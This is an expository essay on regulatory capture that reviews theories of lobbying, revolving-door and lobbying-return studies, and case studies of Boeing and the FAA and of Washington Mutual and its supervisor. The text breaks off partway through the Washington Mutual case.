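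In a 1975 note, Stigler told researchers to deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual effects. The economist Roger Noll saw a danger in this, because every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss give the example of US limits on cotton dust in the workplace. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had complied, and presumed that they now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. He may have been right, but the rule could also have survived because the public supported it, or because American political institutions make any rule hard to change.

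Executives rarely write down that they intend to harm the public, so this standard will miss some real cases. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think researchers now wrongly find capture far more often than they overlook it. Even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider probably the closest American case to full proof, there is too little evidence that the airlines caused the policy. Failing to prove capture therefore doesn't show that an agency is independent. Counting only proven cases would understate how often capture happens, while counting accusations would probably overstate it.

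### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off without the regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. They call it weak if the regulation still does some good, but less than it should. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, put the difference into a simple formula. If a regulation has benefits *B* and costs *K*, and capture reduces its value by *C*, the public is left with

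B − K − C

Capture is strong when this falls below the level that makes the regulation worth having. In the invented figures below, that level is zero.

| Yearly value without capture (B − K) | Lost to capture (C) | What is left | Kind of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $100 million | $200 million | Weak |
| $300 million | $400 million | −$100 million | Strong |
| $10 billion | $4 billion | $6 billion | Weak |

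Weak capture can therefore do more damage than strong capture, as the bottom row shows. A legislature can use the distinction to decide whether to keep the regulation, but it is a poor guide to how much influence the industry has. Abolishing the regulation in that case to punish the industry would cost the public another $6 billion a year.

Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. They base this on past research and on their contributors' studies of particular agencies, most of them American. Those studies are good evidence that agencies can resist an industry, but they can't show how many do.

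In Stigler's account, industries wanted rules that kept rivals out. Carpenter and Moss call influence that weakens or removes rules "corrosive capture", and they think it has become the more common kind. An industry might persuade an agency to inspect less often, or to declare that a lenient federal rule overrides stricter state laws (preemption). Banks can also choose a legal form that puts them under the least demanding regulator. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argues that "capture" is no longer a useful word because firms now mostly want lighter regulation, not regulation they can use against competitors. Carpenter and Moss keep the word because the public loses in the same way whether an industry seeks more regulation or less.

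The remedy depends on whether capture has created rules that protect incumbents or weakened rules that limit them. Abolishing a protective rule takes away something incumbents value, but if the industry has already weakened a rule, abolishing it gives the industry the rest of what it wanted. Where this weakening, called corrosive capture, is strong, Carpenter and Moss suggest replacing the agency or the policy with one that can impose the necessary limits.

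An industry may prefer a weak agency to none. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have often quoted this letter as proof that the railroads had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected. The letter does show why an industry might defend a regulator that does very little.

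### Lobbying as purchase, information or free labour

Researchers have explained lobbying in three ways, and each implies a different place to look for an industry's influence. One is that groups buy legislators' votes with campaign money. If so, they should spend most on undecided legislators who could tip the result, and little on those who already agree.

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) lists several facts that fit badly with the view that contributions buy votes. Political action committees, which collect donations and pass them on to candidates, give most to legislators who already share their views. The median contribution was well under $1,000. One careful study concluded that farm groups had bought votes on a 1985 farm bill by giving an extra $180, which would mean legislators sold their votes for almost nothing. Neither side can enforce a trade of money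 for votes, and groups with no campaign money still get plenty of access.

Lobbying may instead supply information. A legislator may not know what a bill would do or how her constituents feel about it, and a lobbyist can tell her. He has a reason to mislead her, so she has to decide how far to believe him. On this account too, lobbyists should concentrate on undecided legislators, who are the easiest to persuade. In practice they mostly visit their allies. In a refined version of the theory, they do this to counter the other side's lobbying, but that version predicts that they would visit only allies who might waver, and would make fewer visits to them than to undecided legislators.

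Information seems to affect some decisions. Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013) studied bills to suspend US tariffs on particular imported inputs between 1999 and 2006. For a given level of lobbying spending, Congress was less likely to grant a suspension when more firms that competed with the imports objected. Ludema and colleagues infer that the firms' messages contained information relevant to the decision. The objections might also have mattered because they showed legislators which employers a suspension would offend.

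Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists mainly give free labour to legislators who already agree with them. Suppose a congresswoman wants to help both dairy farmers and renters but has enough staff for only one bill. A dairy lobbyist offers to draft the text, find the cost figures and work out who will vote for it. Her opinions stay the same, but the dairy bill now takes so little of her staff's time that she chooses it. Hall and Deardorff call this a legislative subsidy. Their theory explains why lobbyists spend so much time with allies, and why legislators welcome experts who have no money to donate. It also predicts that lobbying will change how hard legislators work for a cause more than how they vote.

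A researcher who compared the congresswoman's votes before and after the lobbyist's visits would find no influence. Yet if dairy farmers can pay for lobbyists and renters can't, Congress will do more for dairy farmers even if every member votes according to her conscience. Hall and Miler extend the argument to regulatory agencies. Legislators usually have little time or incentive to intervene in an agency's decisions, and lobbyists can make it easier by doing some of the work. By intervening, legislators warn the agency that ignoring them could lead to an investigation or sanctions.

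Hall and Deardorff say their theory complements the other two, so a single campaign might combine all three. Whether the campaign improves the decision depends on what the official would have done without it. A maker of solvents that knows a proposed filter will catch fire helps everyone by telling the agency. Its information is most useful when the agency can check it or hear from someone with a reason to contradict it. Free labour can also help the public if it lets a legislator pursue a good bill she would otherwise have dropped, though the benefit is uneven when only one side can afford to offer it. Buying a vote has no such benefit, because the payment gives the legislator no information about whether the bill is any good.

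### Officials who believe what the industry believes

Most theories of capture assume that officials get something in return for favoring an industry, such as a donation, a later job or a quiet life. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes how an industry can win over officials who sincerely want to serve the public. Kwak argues that regulators, like everyone else, form opinions partly for reasons other than evidence or self-interest, and that interest groups can exploit this.

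Kwak, as quoted in ProMarket, describes how group identity influences regulators, who are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as part of their own group. The other two influences are status and relationships. A bank regulator who trained as an economist may find a bank's economist easier to believe than a tenants' organiser. She may assume that a banker who earns thirty times her salary understands markets better than she does. If their children go to the same school, she will have to face him after ruling against him, but she may never meet the borrowers.

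Kwak opens with a dispute that shows how hard such influence is to prove. In 1992 a Californian sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, so that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had placed its card business, would apply. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. The timing looks suspicious, but one can argue that sparing banks from fifty sets of state rules makes credit cheaper, and the regulator may simply have thought that this was what the statute meant. Kwak similarly argues that the 2007–2009 financial crisis alone doesn't prove that the deregulation before it was unreasonable when regulators adopted it, because reasonable policies can still turn out badly.

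Carpenter and Moss hold cultural capture to the same standard of proof as other kinds, counting a change in officials' outlook only if it harmed the public and firms deliberately worked to bring it about. An official who picked up the industry's assumptions at university, with no help from the industry, is therefore not captured, even if she makes the same decisions as one whom lobbyists had cultivated for years. This rule is sensible for assigning blame but less useful for predicting whether an agency will restrain a firm, because the firm benefits equally in both cases.

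Cass Sunstein rejects Stigler's general claim. In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, he argues that officials who issue a costly rule very probably believe it is a good idea. He also asks what Stigler could have meant by an industry "acquiring" regulation, since nobody buys or sells it. Companies do ask for meetings, and some threaten to support a political opponent, but he says they do this mostly to prevent rules. Anyone who offers an interest-group explanation should therefore say how the group's wishes became the official's decision.

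An official's sincerity does not rule out capture, because Carpenter and Moss's definition depends on what the industry intended. Suppose solvent manufacturers pay for ten studies and publish only the four that found no harm. An official who reads those four may sincerely believe that 50 parts per million is safe, and the manufacturers will have got the limit they wanted without offering her anything.

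Sunstein describes a similar idea, "epistemic capture", in which officials, without any threat or promise, come to believe things that are false or only part of the truth. His term is broader than Carpenter and Moss's, since journalists, activists or members of the official's own party can also mislead her. In either sense, it is more useful to find out who supplied the official's evidence and whether anyone with different evidence had a hearing, because asking whether she meant well will reveal little.

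### Applying the definition to awkward examples

A firm that asks for regulation shows that it expects to benefit, but the public may benefit too. According to Reason (1986), a libertarian magazine, the electricity magnate Samuel Insull urged other utility owners to accept state commissions that would set their rates. He told them the rates might be slightly lower than they wanted but higher than under full competition. Peltzman's model also predicts rates in that range. The economic historian Gregg Jarrell later found that in the states that regulated first, utilities' prices and profits rose and their output fell. This is unusually good evidence of capture because it combines a stated intention with a loss to customers, though the early states may have differed from the rest in other ways.

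Other requests for regulation are harder to judge. Lancieri and colleagues mention that the computer maker Hewlett Packard pushed for stricter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs. If the controls prevented enough pollution to justify their cost, they benefited the public as well as Hewlett Packard, and this would not be capture even though the company's motive was selfish.

An agency that sides with an industry because the evidence supports the industry's position has not been captured either. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies for broadcasting, and historians and economists often attributed the decision to pressure from stations that wanted to keep competitors off the air. Moss and Carpenter report that a closer study found no sign of improper pressure by the broadcasters. Listeners and equipment manufacturers had also backed the decision,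 which kept costs down and protected the quality of reception.

Capture is harder to identify when the agency depends on the industry for its evidence, because its decisions will then tend to favour the firms. Moss and Carpenter cite the political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that in a very complex business this may still be the best outcome for the public, if the alternatives are a ban or no regulation.

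Sometimes a legislature tells an agency to promote the industry it regulates. Officials who obey are doing their job, so anyone who suspects capture has to look at how the legislature came to write that instruction. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, many commentators said the oil industry had captured the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling. According to Moss and Carpenter's summary, Christopher Carrigan's study found that the industry had influence, but that voters and legislators had also pushed the agency in the same direction and given it aims that might conflict. If voters wanted the oil and the jobs, the agency's leniency was at least partly democratic.

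The same reasoning applies to an agency that can't afford inspections. If the industry lobbied to cut the agency's budget to avoid being inspected, and the cut harmed the public, the cut is evidence of corrosive capture, even if every remaining inspector is honest and hard-working.

Cases are hardest to classify when a moral campaign and a profit-seeker support the same rule. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after laws in the American South that banned liquor sales on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws in public, and bootleggers quietly supported them because they closed the bootleggers' legal competitors for the day. Such alliances help politicians, who can please the bootleggers while citing the Baptists' reasons. Susan Dudley, who retells the story in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, suggests that Amazon's support for a higher federal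 minimum wage may follow the same pattern, because smaller competitors would find it harder to pay.

The bootleggers' profits don't prove that the law was bad or that the bootleggers caused it. If the Baptists had enough votes to pass it alone, the bootleggers were just lucky. The bootleggers' influence would be easier to detect in details that the Baptists had no reason to want. Suppose the bill punished anyone who sold liquor on a Sunday, and a late amendment limited the penalties to licensed shops. That change would greatly benefit the bootleggers without helping the Baptists.

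## The channels of influence and what has been measured

Anyone who alleges capture has to prove it one agency at a time, but researchers can measure the influence behind it across many agencies. A firm can offer officials jobs, pay lobbyists, supply the information an agency works from, or choose which agency will supervise it. Economists know more about the first two than the last two, because jobs and lobbying fees leave public records.

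### Jobs after government

The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it regulates, and researchers also use the term for congressional aides who become lobbyists. A former official can use her contacts to help a firm, and a serving official can go easy on a firm that might hire him later.

People who had worked for the federal government brought in 56% of the revenue of US lobbying firms between 1998 and 2008. Lobbyists tend to say that clients pay for their ability and their knowledge of how government works, while critics say that clients pay for friends in office. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two explanations by studying lobbyists who used to work for a senator. When the senator retires, dies or loses an election, the lobbyist loses a connection but keeps the same ability and knowledge.

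They matched the reports that lobbying firms had to file every six months with records of congressional employment, and estimated

R = a + β·P + controls

where *R* is the logarithm of the revenue from all the contracts a lobbyist works on, *a* is a constant specific to that lobbyist, and *P* is the number of her former bosses still serving in Congress. The controls include her experience and the changing fortunes of other lobbyists with ties to the same party and chamber. Because *a* absorbs whatever is permanent about her, including talent, β depends only on what happens when *P* changes.

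When a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator lost 24% of their contract revenue, or about $182,000 a year for the median lobbyist. Their revenue had not been falling beforehand, but it dropped within six months of the departure and was still about 20% lower three years later. The loss was 36% if the senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31% if the senator had sat on Appropriations, but indistinguishable from zero if the senator had sat on neither. Departures from the House had little effect on average, though lobbyists who had worked for members of its tax-writing committee lost 35%.

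This is strong evidence that clients pay for access to particular people, but it doesn't show what they get for their money. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues had no data on legislative results, and infer only that clients expect a return. A client might be buying a favour, or just a lobbyist who knows which arguments the senator takes seriously. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues think their results fit poorly with Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists lend free labour to legislators who already agree with them, but the results are compatible with the theory if a senator would rather accept such help from someone he trusts.

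Patent examiners are a rare case in which researchers can see what officials do for a firm before it hires them. Many examiners leave the US patent office within a few years for law firms that file patent applications for inventors. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while one with a law degree can start at a law firm on as much as $160,000. The cover sheet of each official letter lists the examiner and the law firm, so each knows who the other is.

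Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million patent applications to the later careers of the examiners who decided them. The patent office assigns applications within each specialised unit more or less at random, so an examiner can't easily choose a favoured firm's strongest applications. In the strictest comparison, which adjusts for each examiner's and each firm's usual grant rate, examiners' grant rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them. The average grant rate was 63%. Looser comparisons put the difference as high as 11.9 points.

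Examiners seem to have been lenient towards future employers partly because they wanted jobs, not just because they admired firms that file good applications. If admiration were the only reason, the patents they granted to those firms should have been at least as good as the rest, but later patents cited them 21 to 27% less often. Examiners who left were also lenient towards firms near their old universities, and towards firms that never hired them but had offices in the same postal district as the firm that did. Examiners who stayed showed no such preference for firms near their old universities. Leniency towards future employers averaged 16 points in years of strong job growth, but 7.4 in weak years, when few firms were hiring.

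Tabakovic and Wollmann consider these patterns consistent with capture, though their study is a working paper that has not gone through peer review. The patterns could arise without a deal, since an examiner who hopes to work for a firm may just avoid annoying it. The evidence therefore does not fully meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires intent and action by the industry. The study also gives a reason not to ban such moves. Apart from their decisions on likely employers, the examiners who left seem to have done better work than their colleagues, since the patents they granted received 6 to 9% more citations.

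The prospect of private work can also make an official tougher. Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets, often leave for firms that defend companies against it. A lawyer who wants such a job might be lenient with defendants, or she might try to win large cases to show her skill. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. It measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

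SEC lawyers who left for firms that specialised in SEC cases had been tougher than their colleagues. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for this specialisation, rather than a middling one, was associated with tougher outcomes in the lawyer's earlier SEC cases: 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. But some outcomes were weaker when these lawyers had worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when they joined firms with many former SEC staff.

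The study's main weakness is that it starts only after the SEC has filed charges. The SEC does not publish data on companies it investigated but did not charge, and dropping a case would be the easiest favour to hide. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC could hardly have dropped, and found no sign that its lawyers went easier in those. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, still doubts that such statistics can detect the revolving door's subtler effects. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* made this point about Robert Khuzami, a former head of SEC enforcement, who had cited a study of SEC lawyers' careers to defend the practice.

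The patent and SEC results are compatible because the law firms that hire these officials benefit from different behavior. A patent law firm represents applicants before the examiners it may later hire, so it gains directly from their leniency. A firm that defends companies against the SEC hires the agency's lawyers for what they can do in later cases, and tough enforcement brings it more clients. The risk of favoritism therefore seems greatest where officials rule on the firms they hope to join.

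*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) also reports, from a survey of the research, that scholars' views of the revolving door vary with the agency they study. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, called the research on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, their own concern is cultural bias among the heads of the SEC's divisions. That is closer to the influence Kwak described, in which officials come to share an industry's outlook, than to favours for a future employer.

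### What lobbying money buys

The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 let US companies bring home foreign profits for a limited time at a tax rate of no more than 5.25%, instead of the usual 35%. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) estimated the return on lobbying by using companies' audited tax disclosures to compare their tax savings with their lobbying spending. The 93 firms that lobbied spent $282.7 million and saved $62.5 billion, or more than $220 for each dollar spent on lobbying. The drug maker Eli Lilly alone spent $8.52 million and gained over $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby* (2009).

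But the $220 figure includes the whole tax saving, which is correct only if Congress would certainly have refused the tax break without lobbying. Firms that did not lobby got the same low rate, and they brought home about $90 billion of the $298 billion in the study. The same calculation would give them an infinite return, because they spent nothing on lobbying. The study also covers only one successful campaign, so it can't show what the average campaign earns. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether such a return is normal. A WFIT radio report on the study (2012) adds that some companies probably lose money on lobbying.

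The true return depends on how much the lobbying changed the odds of the tax break. An increase of ten percentage points would make the lobbying worth an expected $6.25 billion, or about $22 per dollar spent, while an increase of one point would make it worth $625 million, or $2.21 per dollar. The firms would have broken even with an increase of less than half a point.

Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated how much lobbying changed the odds that US energy policies would be enacted in 2007 and 2008. A bill can fail while parts of it survive in another, so she used text matching to follow 538 separate policies through 445 bills. Congress enacted 45 of the policies. She grouped the biggest lobbying spenders into four coalitions, for coal, oil and gas, nuclear power, and renewable energy.

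Companies report their total lobbying spending but not how much they spend on each policy. To make up for the missing figures, Kang built a model in which a coalition keeps spending on a policy until another dollar would bring in less than a dollar of expected benefit. She then fitted the model to the coalitions' total spending, the policies they lobbied on and what Congress enacted. This gave her estimates of how much spending changes a policy's chance of being enacted and how much the policy is worth to each coalition.

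Lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by 0.054 percentage points on average and by about 0.4 points at most. Where both sides lobbied, opposing coalitions cancelled out about 20% of each other's influence, but the effect was small mainly because spending had little influence even without opposition. Lobbying was still profitable, with average returns of 137 to 152%, because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition.

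The net benefit of lobbying on a policy is

(P₁ − P₀) × v − s − c

where *P₁* is the chance of enactment if the coalition lobbies, *P₀* the chance if it stays out and the others adjust their spending, *v* the policy's value to the coalition, *s* its spending, and *c* any further cost of taking part. For a coalition that opposes the policy, *v* is negative, so lowering the odds counts as a gain. Kang estimates that the average policy was worth $802 million to the coal coalition, which spent an average of $291,588 on each policy it lobbied on. The table applies the formula to those figures, leaving out *c*.

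| Change in the odds (percentage points) | Expected gain | Gain after spending | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $160,000 | −$131,000 | −45% |
| 0.05 | $401,000 | $109,000 | 38% |
| 0.09 | $722,000 | $430,000 | 148% |
| 1 | $8.02 million | $7.73 million | 2,650% |

Kang's estimated return of 146% for coal corresponds to a change of about 0.09 percentage points in a policy's chance of enactment. The coal coalition would earn that return if its lobbying decided the outcome of about one policy in 1,100. Kang's overall average is 0.054 points, which differs partly because it combines the effects of opposing coalitions and partly because stakes and influence vary between policies. *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (Kang 2015) puts the total value of the policies to major oil companies at over $400 billion and the companies' spending at $160 million. They would have broken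 even on a change of 0.04 points.

Lobbying seems to work better for stopping a policy than for passing one. In Kang's model, spending $3 million against a policy that would otherwise be certain to pass lowers its chance by 1.19 percentage points, although the margin of error includes zero. Spending the same amount for a policy that would otherwise have no chance raises its chance by 0.05 points. This is plausible because a proposal has to survive every stage in Congress, while its opponents need to stop it at only one. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes a similar result for a major US climate bill of 2009, where firms that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively. But the difference disappears when Kang assumes another relationship between spending and the chance of passage, so it may partly reflect her choice of model.

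Her estimates of returns also rely on the assumption that coalitions spend sensibly. Nobody can observe what most policies are worth to an industry, so she infers it partly from what the industry spent. If a coalition wasted money, the model could overstate the policy's value. One reassuring check uses 27 policies, most of them for renewable energy, for which Kang found that Congress had stated how much the government would spend. The average was $736 million, close to her model's average estimate of $770 million for policies aimed at renewable energy. A less reassuring check is that the model predicts about 5% of the policies on which nobody lobbied would pass, but none did.

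Lobbying reports are unreliable. Cunningham (2025) found that the share of tax-lobbying reports that complied with disclosure law fell from almost 90% in 2008 to less than half in 2017, before recovering to about 60% by 2019. Compliance was lower in reports filed for larger firms. Some lobbying never appears in a report, and Nagaraj looked for it in the movements of 179 million smartphones. If companies spend more than they disclose, simple ratios of benefits to reported spending exaggerate the return. If the firms in the tax study had spent twice what they reported, the $220 return would fall to $110.

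### Too little information, or too much

Companies can also influence a rule by supplying facts during the public comment period. A court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important comment, so a well-documented objection is hard to dismiss. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, tested whether businesses benefit from this more than other commenters do. It compared the changes requested in almost 1,700 comments with the changes agencies made after the comment period to more than 30 US rules from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. Businesses had more influence where they submitted a larger share of the comments.

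However, an agency may change a rule because a business gave it better evidence, or because the agency proposed a strict version first, planning to compromise. The comparison can't distinguish these cases from undue influence.

Later research has not settled the question, according to a review in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). Further work by Yackee and others found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence. But researchers who used software to compare large numbers of comments with final rules found at best a weak link between them. Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text, which suggests that a citation can be a misleading sign of influence. Agencies often cited comments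 from well-resourced groups only to reject them, which Love thinks helps the rule survive in court.

The duty to consider comments can also overwhelm an agency. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this "information capture" in 2010. Suppose an agency proposes a limit on a solvent, and the manufacturers respond with 3,000 pages containing 40 technical objections. Writing them costs little compared with what is at stake, and the manufacturers may be unable to raise an objection in court if they leave it out now. The agency has to work through all 40 in case a judge asks about one. A patients' group that can't afford a toxicologist soon loses track and gives up. The agency then hears from only one side on most of the objections, and the easiest way to dispose of an objection is to concede it.

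The firm gains here by disclosing so much that nobody else can keep up, whereas in Laffont and Tirole's theory it gains by hiding a finding from the legislature. Rules against bribery or secrecy would not stop this, because every page it discloses could be accurate and no official has to want a job or a donation.

Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 comments that US agencies received on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI. Companies' comments contained less evidence than others of the same length, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were swamping agencies with technical evidence. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone produce information capture.

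That conclusion is fair for citations, but Wagner's argument is about bulk and complexity. Tran and colleagues also removed reports attached to comments, where a company might well put most of its technical material. Comments arrive only after an agency has published a proposal or asked for views, so they leave out whatever companies told it earlier.

### Choosing the supervisor

Sometimes a firm can switch regulators instead of persuading the one it has. A US bank can operate under a state or a national charter, and its choice helps determine who supervises it. Supervisors depend partly on fees from the banks they oversee, so a strict supervisor risks losing banks and their fees. This competition can lower standards even if no official favours any particular bank.

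Weak banks may seek out lenient supervisors, which makes it hard to measure how much a supervisor matters. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi avoided this problem in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) by comparing how state and federal supervisors treated the same bank under the same rules. The comparison was possible because US law has the two take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule.

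Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and the states partly offset these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse assets and higher capital ratios under federal supervision. Bank failures were more common where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones.

A bank could therefore gain by choosing its supervisor, but this does not mean that banks had captured the state agencies. Agarwal and his colleagues attribute the gap to the weight supervisors gave the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. They found no evidence that state officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. Tabakovic and Wollmann also count the study among those that did not find capture. The study does not measure how many banks change their charter to get an easier supervisor, because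 it relies on a rotation that the banks did not choose.

### Influence at the margin

The estimated effects on patents and energy policy are too small to mean that industry controls outcomes. At least one coalition lobbied on 460 of the policies that Kang followed. Lobbying changed those policies' chances of enactment by an average of 0.054 percentage points, which is equivalent to changing the outcome of about a quarter of one policy in two years. Even the top of her margin of error implies only about two policies. At the patent office, examiners who later joined law firms handled 7% of applications. Even if all of those applications had come from the examiners' future employers, an extra 11.9 percentage points of leniency would have raised the overall grant rate by only about 0.8 percentage points.

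These figures don't rule out other kinds of control, because each study compares firms, officials or proposals within the same system. If every examiner were too generous to every applicant, those who later joined law firms would not stand out. The SEC study would miss a company that persuaded officials never to charge it. Kang warns that lobbyists may affect which proposals reach Congress at all, and her data contain only those that did. An industry that kept a carbon tax from becoming a bill would have gained a great deal without changing any of her results. To find such influence, researchers need to know what officials considered and rejected, and the best records of that usually come from investigations after something has gone badly wrong.

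## Cases in which the regulator gave way

Inquiries that can demand a company's records sometimes find minutes, contracts and emails that show what the company was trying to do, evidence that statistical studies of lobbying lack. Official bodies in the United States and Japan investigated each of the five failures described here. A failure counts as capture only if it meets Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires, among other things, proof that the industry intended the harm to the public interest and helped cause it. Because inquiries usually follow disasters, these cases can show how a regulator loses control of a firm but not how often this happens.

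### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

When Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, Boeing responded by updating the 737, a design from the 1960s. The updated plane, the 737 MAX, would be cheaper for airlines to adopt if their 737 pilots could switch to it without simulator training. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the regulator required such training. Southwest later had 200 on firm order and options on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

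The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the power to refuse to certify the aircraft, decide how much training pilots needed, fine Boeing and ground the fleet. But it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Under a programme that the FAA restructured in 2005, authorized representatives, whom Boeing employed and paid, verified designs on the agency's behalf.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of its wings to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of them. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

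In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. The committee's staff found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing replied that the rules did not require it to share those documents.

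Boeing also played down the MCAS software. Minutes of a June 2013 meeting record a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring a "greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

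A cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and decided, with an authorized representative's consent, to wait until 2020 to fix it. It told its customers only after the first crash. By then it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

FAA managers had sometimes overruled their engineers in Boeing's favour, and in an internal survey 56% of staff in the certification service said outsiders had too much influence on the agency. By 2015 the FAA was pursuing 13 enforcement investigations against Boeing. It settled them all for $12 million, with another $24 million due if the company did not improve. Boeing had made more than $80 billion in gross profit over the previous five years or so.

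The minutes and the Southwest contract leave little doubt that Boeing wanted to avoid a training requirement and shaped what it told the FAA to that end. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit recounts in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). But a jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors tried, so the evidence against the company is stronger than the evidence against any individual.

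A faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, although it estimated that December that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without one. In March 2019 the same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed another 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

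The criminal case against Boeing ended without a trial. The Justice Department charged the company in 2021 but agreed to defer prosecution, and in 2024 it said Boeing had broken that agreement. In 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute in return for $1.1 billion in fines and remedial measures. The judge who dismissed the charge wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", FlightGlobal reported, but said he had no authority to refuse. In March 2026 the appeals court rejected a challenge from the victims' families.

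The committee's staff call all this "regulatory capture". The term fits the times when FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers, though the staff's clearest example concerns lightning protection on a different aircraft. It fits MCAS less well, because most of what went wrong there was evasion, and a company that controlled its regulator would not have needed to mislead it. The delegation programme made evasion easy, but it applied to other manufacturers too, and a regulator can hardly employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. The case only partly meets Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Boeing's intent is well documented but its responsibility for the FAA's dependence on it is not.

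### Washington Mutual and the Office of Thrift Supervision

Washington Mutual (WaMu), a savings bank, or thrift, with about $300 billion in assets, was the sixth-largest deposit-taking institution in the United States. It wanted to keep making high-risk mortgages and selling them to investors.

Washington Mutual's (WaMu's) main supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a Treasury agency that Congress created in 1989 after an earlier wave of thrift failures. The OTS could lower a thrift's rating, order it to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) could also examine WaMu, and had reason to, since it insured more than $188 billion in deposits there.

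The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was funded by fees from the thrifts it supervised, and Washington Mutual (WaMu) alone paid 12% to 15% of those fees. Thrifts, like other banks, could change their charter and supervisor, so the OTS risked losing that income if it angered WaMu. Lenders could also switch to the OTS, as Countrywide, one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, did by becoming a thrift in 2007.

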